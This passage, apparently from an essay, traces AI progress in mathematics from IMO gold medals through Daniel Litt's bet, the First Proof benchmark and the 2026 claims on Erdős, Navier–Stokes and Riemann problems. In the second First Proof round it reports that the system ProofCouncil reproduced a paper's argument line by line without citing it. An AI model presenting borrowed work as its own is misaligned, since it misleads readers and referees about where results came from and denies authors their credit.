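| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO 2024 | 28 | problems translated by hand; up to three days |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek R1, best of six models | US olympiad 2025 | 2 | average of four attempts |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best public model | IMO 2025 | 13 | best of 32 candidates per attempt |
| July 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | IMO 2025 | 35 | contest time limits; graders chosen by OpenAI |
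| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | IMO 2025 | 35 | contest time limits; IMO graders |
| July 2026 | systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | IMO 2026 | 42 | scores announced by the companies |

### What the laboratories changed

Neither company published its method in full. OpenAI's core team of three worked on the project for two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They used reinforcement learning without Lean and said they had found a general way to train models on tasks whose results are hard to verify, but did not explain how it worked. The model reasoned for hours, whereas o1 had reasoned for seconds.

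Google said more about how it prepared Deep Think. It trained the model with new reinforcement-learning techniques on data that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave the model more thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and some general hints on approaching IMO questions.

Problem 6 provides the clearest sign of a real change since March. The contestant has to place rectangular tiles on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. An obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles, and the minimum is 2,112. OpenAI's model did not find the minimum and submitted nothing. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model "knew" it had no correct solution. If so, it could recognize when it had failed to solve a problem, which none of the six models in March could do, although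 the evidence is OpenAI's own account. On the other five problems, both models had to submit a single proof for each, and none of the proofs contained a gap. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes this reliability as the real achievement.

The same article argues that the mathematics was not new for AI. Evan Chen, a US team coach who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, gave the five solved problems ratings between 5 and 25. He rated the unsolved Problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal". AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, so the year's problems were unusually favourable to the models.

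Problem 1 was the easiest of the year for students, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's test. In the problem, n straight lines must cover a triangular array of dots with n dots along each side, and the solver must find how many of the lines can be parallel to none of the sides. The outer edge has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that does not lie along a side touches at most two of them. If no line lay along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge dots, which is too few when n is 4 or more. Some line must therefore lie along a side. Removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines, and repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which is easy to check by hand. The two gold-winning models needed paragraphs of algebra for the step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence.

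### How the public scores misled

MathArena's figure of 31% was accurate for the models it tested, but many readers were wrong to take it as the state of AI. Evaluators outside the companies can test only what the companies release, and OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for many months. Noam Brown of OpenAI called OpenAI's gold-medal result "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". In 2021, Wei's doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast the best score on the MATH benchmark in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) records that Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

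Public models could also do more than the usual tests showed, as with MATH before Minerva. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported reaching gold level with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, without further training, by using a program that had the model check and revise its own proofs. That claim is weaker evidence than the official results because it came after the contest and nobody had registered the method in advance. It still suggests that the gap between 13 and 35 points was smaller than it looked. TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, guessed that OpenAI's model might have been only slightly better than the public ones but made hundreds of attempts. Extra attempts can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's 13 points already came from choosing among 32 candidates.

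Burnham published forecasts shortly before the contest. He gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released a result for it, a 60% chance that a general language model would solve at least three problems, and only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Two models then solved problem 3. Burnham replied that it was unusually easy for a problem 3, since more than 15% of the students had solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. That is a fair point about the solution's significance, but his forecast had specified problem 3, so the event he had given a 5% chance did happen. He also admitted that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

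### How the two forecasts came out

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would decide whether an AI had won gold. He would accept proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The system had to keep to the time limits and submit one proof per problem, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions. After he posted this, traders put the chance of gold at 45%. When the results came in, he confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

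In the same comment, he called the error a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most. He said he had probably also kept his final figure low to stay consistent with his first, lower guess. But the main reason he gave was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

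AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the gold medal as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, but he gave it a 16% chance, which means he thought it probably would not happen. His Brier score is (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71 and Christiano's is (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both did much worse than a forecaster who had answered 50%. Christiano judged which problems would be hard for machines better than he judged when a machine would win gold. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and no AI solved problem 6 in 2025, which was a combinatorics problem.

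The gold medals came about three years and five months after Christiano's post. They came less than four months after the paper by Petrov and colleagues, who had doubted only the models and methods of the time.

### Objections to the results

Terence Tao pointed out that small changes to a contest can turn a student who might not win bronze into a reliable gold medallist. The organisers might allow days instead of hours, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or let six students work together and submit only their best solution. A team could also withdraw quietly if it did badly. Tao therefore declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

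Some of these objections apply to 2024 more than to 2025. AlphaProof had extra days and translated problems. According to their developers, the 2025 models read the official text and kept to the time limits, without internet access or other tools, though Kontorovich writes that DeepMind's model still called on a geometry system. Parallel reasoning does resemble a team of students pooling their work, and Google's hints resemble a coach's advice. Neither company said how much computing power it had used, so outsiders could not compare the cost with that of the public models or tell how much of the gain came from spending more.

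It is harder to rule out that some companies withdrew quietly, since they don't have to announce a failure. Such withdrawals would affect comparisons between companies, but they would not cast doubt on the gold medals, because a single sound result is enough to show that AI could do the task.

Google has better evidence for its score than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each proof and required them to agree. It also published the proofs, so anyone could look for mistakes, and a serious one would probably have been found quickly. The proofs were in clumsy, clipped English, however, which some mathematicians found almost impenetrable.

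AI had not mastered the contest by winning gold in 2025, since several students had perfect scores that year. That September, Kontorovich suggested that leading companies might skip the 2026 contest because the problems would be trivially easy for their systems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students matched them, NDTV reported. AI had thus mastered the IMO a year after reaching gold and about four years and five months after Christiano's post.

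Many mathematicians doubted that olympiad skill would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was no help to any of the research mathematicians there. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, by contrast, was written by a mathematics professor who had not made the US team at school. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found the AI systems' gold medals immensely impressive but noted that research problems can take far longer. Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, while one of Litt's recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017.

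## Daniel Litt's bet against an AI-written research paper

On 9 March 2025, four months before the gold medals, Daniel Litt, who works in algebraic geometry and number theory, started a social-media thread mocking what he saw as exaggerated claims about AI. "They're going to automate you," he wrote, adding that AI would smell flowers for you too. He said AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, expected it sooner and proposed a bet on when it would happen. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost.

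Litt's doubt was narrower than the tone of his thread suggested. He thought it quite likely that by 2030 AI would be involved in a paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, but quite unlikely that it would produce one on its own.

### The terms and the odds

Besiroglu (2025) gives the fullest version of the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a public market on the same question on the prediction-market site Manifold. The best AI models of March 2030 would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025. They would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician write one. Litt would judge the quality himself, so no journal would have to accept the papers.

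In comments on the market, Litt added that the capability had to be repeatable. One lucky counterexample to a famous conjecture would not be enough, but he made an exception for something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

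At these stakes, the bet was attractive to Litt if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding, and to Besiroglu if he thought the chance was higher. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, Litt wins $250 with probability 1 − p and loses $750 with probability p. His expected gain is 250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1,000p dollars, which is zero when p = 0.25. Taking the bet doesn't show how far below 25% Litt's estimate was, though he later accepted that figure as a fair description of his view.

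The resolution criterion had two weaknesses. Litt was both a bettor and the judge, which he tried to offset by promising to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. The standard of quality was also loosely defined. In February 2026 Litt recalled it as the level of "the best few papers published in 2025", a higher bar than an ordinary *Annals* paper, since the journal publishes about 40 a year by one trader's count.

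Traders on Manifold disagreed widely. At one point the market price implied a 63% chance of success. One trader put the chance in the single digits because current models made serious mistakes on any nonstandard question. He thought 25 pages of original reasoning without an error would require a completely different approach.

### Litt's view from July 2025 to August 2026

The olympiad results of July 2025 did not persuade Litt that AI would soon do research. In a post that Willison quoted, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." He listed obstacles to autonomous research: long tasks, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that many of these also kept AI from doing other jobs.

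He gave a more detailed account in an interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) dates to January 2026. He thought the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or medium IMO problem, and that its abilities were very uneven. Models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could explore by writing code. He rated them lower in algebraic geometry and number theory (the subject of the bet), where they mostly searched the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and then added one or two steps.

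Litt described two larger gaps. The first was that AI could not do any task that takes a person six months, in mathematics or elsewhere. He said that if models began to manage software projects of that size, he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics soon afterwards. The second was that models could not become familiar with a new mathematical object, which a person does by playing with it for months, working out examples and building intuition. A model could read a paper about a new kind of space, but Litt thought developers would have to train a new model to achieve that familiarity.

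His probabilities in the interview were not very precise. He first said that he had moved further towards his own side of the bet, but later said that 25% felt slightly low and that his forecast rested mainly on "vibes". He gave about a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the Millennium problems in that time.

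Litt changed his mind in February. As many as eight of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, the benchmark built from mathematicians' unpublished work, appeared to have been solved at least partly by AI. "The performance was higher than I expected," he said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The results prompted him to write an essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), saying he now expected to lose the bet. He admitted that he had misjudged existing models as well as future ones. He thought the mistake had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content.

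This was a large change in a short time, but it did not need overwhelming evidence. A 25% chance of losing means odds of 1 to 3, and expecting to lose means odds of at least 1 to 1. The new evidence therefore had to be only three times as likely if Litt was going to lose as if he was going to win. First Proof used fresh research problems, so it was far more relevant to the bet than a school contest.

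Litt conceded in the first week of August 2026, just under 17 months after the bet and more than three and a half years before it was due to end. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten research problems. Litt told Be Giant that the capability he had bet against "still has not happened," but that he expected it very soon.

### Litt's explanation of the error

Litt gave several reasons for having been wrong. The simplest was that he had expected slower progress. He saw that the models of early 2025 lacked some abilities, but they acquired them more easily than he had thought possible.

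He also found that some of the missing abilities were unnecessary. In 2025 the models had read far more mathematics than any person, and Litt reasoned that a human who knew that much would almost certainly be doing excellent research. Since the models were not, he thought they had to be missing something important. He told Nature that nobody knew what made human mathematicians good at mathematics, and that he was puzzled that AI systems were not already making big discoveries. By August 2026 he thought the models still lacked many human skills but could make up for them with superhuman strengths in other areas.

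The interview with Epoch AI contains a plausible account of how breadth of knowledge can do this. A person trying to prove a theorem often realises that some intermediate fact would help. They then have to guess that it might be true and either prove it or find it in the literature, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has absorbed the literature may already have the fact, so it can reach the same theorem with much less reasoning.

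Litt's own work shows how much can depend on knowing the right fact. He came across one problem in a talk in 2016 and solved it only in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved in 2023. He said he might never have recognised that result as relevant if he had worked in isolation. He also recalled that the main idea of one of his favourite papers had been available for years in an online answer to a question he had asked.

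In January, however, Litt had used the same reasoning to argue for caution. He said that benchmarks such as FrontierMath mainly measured knowledge when models took them, so a high score did not predict research ability as it would in a person. This was a good argument about what the scores measured, but it didn't show that knowledge would be of little use in research, where many problems can also be solved by combining known results.

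Epoch AI's data only partly fit this explanation. The writers of the FrontierMath problems had rated each one for the background it required, the length and difficulty of its calculations, and the creativity it demanded. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 both scored worse on problems that needed more background or longer calculations, but no worse on those rated as needing more creativity. Either the models could do without the creativity that a human would need, or the ratings were poor. The lower scores on problems that needed more background suggest that the models' knowledge had limits too.

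Another possible explanation is that AI systems succeed by making many attempts rather than by drawing on broad knowledge. Litt had pointed out that mathematics is so specialised that sometimes only about ten people understand the words in a problem's statement. Such a problem may stay open just because nobody has had time for it, and a system that can make thousands of attempts with little effort will then solve it even without unusual knowledge. He had doubted that there were many easy problems of this kind, because well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have short proofs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a solution came from broad knowledge or many attempts, since AI companies seldom publish their failed attempts.

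Litt had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he told Be Giant was "definitely not true". The good work AI was doing in August covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk from the week after the concession, Litt (2026) noted that some of AI's autonomous results completed the last step of a problem on which people had recently done deep work. Different companies' models also kept solving the same problems. Three groups had found very similar proofs of one conjecture at almost the same time, and at least two of them had used AI.

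Litt had already considered that AI's ability might be uneven, asking in his comments on the Manifold market what should happen if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. A trader called Bayesian gave a probability above 70% that AI would compete with human mathematicians by 2030 but below 35% that it would dominate them, and wrote that only some parts of mathematics are like chess.

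### Whether Litt should have conceded

Litt could not have gained financially by conceding early. Conceding cost him $750 for certain, while waiting had an expected result of 250 − 1,000p dollars, where p is the probability that he would lose. That is better than −$750 for any p below 1. At p = 0.95, for example, waiting was worth −$700, so he gave up an expected $50. For that small sum, he made his change of mind public while it was still informative and no longer had to judge his own bet.

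Under the strict terms of the bet, Litt had not yet lost. It did not matter that the *Annals* had not accepted a paper, but Litt was the judge of quality, and he said that AI did not yet have the capability. His concession was therefore a forecast about the next few years, and it was stronger on some of the terms than on others.

There was strong evidence that the results met the bet's cost limit. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000, but did not disclose how many attempts had failed. At $2,000 an attempt, the bet's limit of $100,000 would pay for 50 attempts, so OpenAI could have failed 49 times for every success and stayed within it. This assumes that the limit applied to the average cost of a successful paper, as one trader understood it.

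Soon after the concession, Anthropic published a number theory paper, written by an unreleased version of Claude, that made significant progress on a question about the distribution of primes. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed. The paper matches the terms of the bet more closely than most AI results do, but one paper does not show that AI can do this repeatedly.

In September, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that existing ones could produce fairly high-quality results for a few dollars. Since the bet depended on his judgement, this comes close to conceding it to Besiroglu, although Litt was writing about mathematics in general, not number theory papers.

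Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Litt's exception for that problem required AI to prove it autonomously. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might be combined. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end. Choosing the setting is the kind of mathematical guidance the bet excluded, so the proof probably does not qualify under a strict reading.

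Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page explanation, not a paper in the usual sense. An *Annals* paper normally lets its readers see why a theorem is true. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Golden (2026) reports that the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted that the computer had checked the proof but did not yet understand it.

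Even so, the proof makes it hard to argue that Litt gave up too soon. An AI system had supplied a decisive idea for the most famous problem in number theory, with more than three years of the bet left to run. Litt had promised to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favour, which would cover any remaining doubt about autonomy or format. If the bet counts as lost, a 25% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56.

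His 15% for the Riemann hypothesis scored worse, at (0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72, and the proof came about ten months into the ten years he had allowed. The forecast that AI alone would solve no Millennium problem is harder to score. The Riemann proof doesn't refute it, because Alpöge guided the work. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) dates OpenAI's solution of another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, to September. That solution might refute the forecast, depending on how much guidance OpenAI's staff gave.

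The bet grew out of a disagreement about whether AI would become better than top mathematicians at research as a whole. By January, Litt had concluded that papers were a poor measure of this. Some of his colleagues write an *Annals* paper every year and he had written one in his career, yet he can prove theorems that they probably could not. In September he still thought AI was arguably weaker than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. He advised mathematicians not to reorganise their profession around those weaknesses, because universities change much more slowly than the models.

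## Open research problems and the change of mind among mathematicians in 2026

Litt was one of many mathematicians who changed their minds in 2026. Most of the evidence came from announcements that AI had solved open problems, though an early one was embarrassingly wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found solutions already in the literature, which was useful but wasn't new mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) explains that the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed they were solved.

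In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several more Erdős problems, and an AI system called Aristotle formalized them in Lean. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), these were still mostly easy problems. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it. In February Google DeepMind reported that its research agent, Aletheia, had solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700 Erdős problems.

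Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had criticised using the problems to measure AI progress. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the site revived them, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. In early 2026 it was therefore reasonable to believe that AI solved only problems that no capable person had seriously tried. This fairly described the results so far, but it gave no reason to expect later results to be similar.

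### First Proof

Models search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or looked it up. Eleven mathematicians started *First Proof* to get around this. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026). They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online before. They first posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on 13 February.

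Most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps, from larger works. The group wrote that the main results of those works were beyond current systems. It had tested the best public models on many of the questions, and they struggled when given only one attempt.

Anyone could enter the first round, using any method. Experts judged that about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions were correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. For some problems, OpenAI had people pick the best of a few attempts, and it conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". In *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". The same round persuaded Litt that he would probably lose his bet. The two views are compatible because Howlett was judging the systems of February 2026,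 while Litt was thinking about those of March 2030.

The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. They had tried the problems on several public models in April, and none of the models had solved any of the ten chosen problems within 30 minutes. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

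*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 70% figure combines the results of four systems and is not the score of any one of them. The best system came close, solving six or seven problems according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Nature reported that the models had fallen short of top mathematicians.

The referees' comments are more informative than the totals. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. On Problem 5, about differential equations with random terms, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On Problem 3, a system called ProofCouncil found an argument that the referees considered new. But it did not identify its main tool as a case of a known conjecture, so it did not find a published theorem that would have extended its result. One would expect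 a program that can only recombine the literature to find the published theorem but not the new argument.

Problem 2 supports the less flattering view. Three systems solved it by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, including its labels, but did not cite it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that this would have counted as plagiarism if a human had done it. They also noticed that AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps too briefly.

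A third round in October added a penalty for wrong answers. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, according to First Proof (2026).

| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | the entrants | about 5 (OpenAI internal model), 6 (Aletheia) |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | First Proof | 7 (ProofCouncil), 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) |
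| October 2026 | 12 pages | First Proof | 9 (ProofCouncil), 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Each round used ten new problems, so a gain of two could be luck. But the organisers had allowed longer proofs, and the cost of the OpenAI run had fallen from $117 to $36. Each of the ten problems in October was solved by at least one system. Citation was still weak, and the referees found it adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

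### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, shortly before the second round, OpenAI announced a much more significant result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A carefully scaled square grid does a little better, giving about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was of the order of n^(4/3).

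An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Litt and Timothy Gowers, published a simplified proof and their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

If n points have on average k partners each at distance one, there are nk/2 pairs. In Erdős's grid, k grows more slowly than any power of n. The model instead built its points from number fields of increasing degree f. These fields extend the ordinary fractions with the solutions of a polynomial equation. As f increases, n and k grow roughly like aᶠ and bᶠ, where a and b are fixed numbers above 1. Then k is about n^(log b / log a), which is a fixed power of n, so the conjecture fails. The gain is tiny,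 since the exponent of n in the number of pairs is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof.

On 16 April, Bloom had put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to answer people who thought all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He believed AI would eventually make progress on a couple of the ten, but progress on this one came 34 days later, sooner than he expected.

Bloom thought a person was unlikely to have solved the problem because they would have had to spend a long time on it, try to disprove what Erdős believed, consider other number fields worth the effort, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. The AI system did all of this. Like Litt, Bloom stressed its wide technical knowledge, but he gave equal weight to its persistence with approaches that a person might have dismissed.

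When Gowers first heard the news on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample after many attempts, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. After seeing the argument, he guessed that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find it.

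Even so, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and he thought no earlier AI proof came close to that standard. He also expected progress to continue, with AI soon solving many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed. He gave no date or number, so the forecast cannot be scored, but the next six months went as he predicted.

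Terence Tao made both optimistic and sceptical predictions about AI. In his 2023 essay *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, he expected that the AI of 2026, if used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. In late 2024 he thought that unassisted AI research was very unlikely within three or four years. About a year and a half later, a model produced the unit distance proof without help once somebody had given it the problem. Whether this refutes his 2024 prediction depends on whether research includes choosing the problem, which he did not specify.

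### The summer of 2026

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. Alpöge's map meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it.

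Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a map, but checking it takes only a calculation, and a proof assistant confirmed it within a day. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to Liu, however, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

The same was true of a result on 12 August. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Alpöge and two collaborators, helped by Claude, found one for each of the twelve sizes below 2,000 with no known example. One of these, 668 by 668, had been the smallest missing case since 2005.

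Each of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August came with a machine-checked proof, though not all were so easy to check by calculation. OpenAI said it had chosen problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result shows that some infinite groups cannot be approximated by shuffles of finitely many objects, which settles whether every group is "sofic". Another refutes Alain Connes's conjecture that certain groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them.

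Lean removed most doubt that the proofs were correct, but it could not show who deserved the credit. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. If so, the results would still be true, but they would be weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas by itself.

Williamson had once doubted that language models would give mathematicians useful answers. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in late July, he told the audience to expect significant change and more capable models. When he wrote up his notes in September, he added that these points had been "not as obvious in July as they appear now".

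In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the congress, Tao (2026) took no position on how capable AI was. He asked readers to suppose that it would soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks. He complained that most of the evidence came from uncontrolled announcements, which often left out the failures, the computing cost and the amount of human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody had compared different models on the same problems, so it was unclear when AI had first become able to solve them.

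These complaints apply to estimates of how often AI succeeds, but have less force against the claim that AI can solve hard problems at all. Adamczewski and Bloom themselves called the AI solutions of three Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a "watershed moment". All three problems had been famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

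On 8 September OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Its agents proved that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the Millennium problem allows such a force, so many people described the problem as solved. Mathematicians had been more interested in fluids that break down without any outside force, and Liu writes that they had expected the forced version to be much easier.

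Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. A dispute followed over credit and over whether OpenAI's formal statement captured the informal problem. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can break down without an outside force. They have not yet released the numerical part.

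OpenAI's agents took 17 hours to verify the September proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) compares this with an old rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, the proof's 166 pages would need 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours. That is about 7,800 times the agents' 17 hours, but the ratio compares person-hours with elapsed time, and many agents were working at once. The agents clearly saved time, but how much money they saved depends on how much computing OpenAI used.

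By then much of the argument among mathematicians was about whether solving problems was the right goal. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter in September calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Some mathematicians went further. Liu mentions a published case for total opposition to AI in mathematics and a new Association for Human Mathematics. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objected to a Caltech event where participants would use $2 million of AI credits to work on open problems. Its signatories said that AI companies took the prestige of new theorems and left mathematicians to check them without pay. People who believed that AI could not do research would have had little reason to write such letters.

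### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts named no human authors.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists some of the results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central assumption in the study of which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another is a method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n^(9/4) steps. A third shows that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. The minimum was already known to be 5, 6 or 7, and Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had a separate task for each value.

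About half of the results were unverified at release, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised ones could have problems. Within days, it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These make up about 2.4% of the total, but this share can't be used to estimate the final error rate, because specialists had barely begun to read the rest. Liu, who helps develop AI tools for mathematics, reports that a checking program called OSVerify found mistakes in eleven of the preprints. Many published papers by humans also contain small mistakes, so the number of proofs that cannot be repaired matters more, but nobody knew that number yet.

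*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first impressions. A group blog began the collection two days after the release. Xiaolei Wu found that the section on group theory contained "almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu had expected this to happen about a year later. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that relied on it, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and thought mathematicians should not retreat to whatever still seemed uniquely human, because that would leave them with a shrinking role.

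Others were angry or worried. Henry Wilton called open problems a resource the community had built up over decades or longer, and compared the release to a tsunami. He thought it would take months to check and digest the proofs, and he criticised OpenAI for not explaining how it had chosen the problems. Henry Bradford worried that talented young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. According to Wu, some mathematicians still said the problems solved in their own fields had not been very important.

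People who write to a blog two days after such news are not a representative sample, but Liu also describes mathematicians as sharply divided. Some promote mathematics generated by AI without any human involvement, while many others want mathematicians to use AI openly and responsibly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The October collection included a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Tim Santens wrote that he had thought this was "complete science fiction". The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function that affect how the primes are spread out have real part exactly ½. This means that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by little more than √x. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much weaker, requiring only that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis 45 days later.

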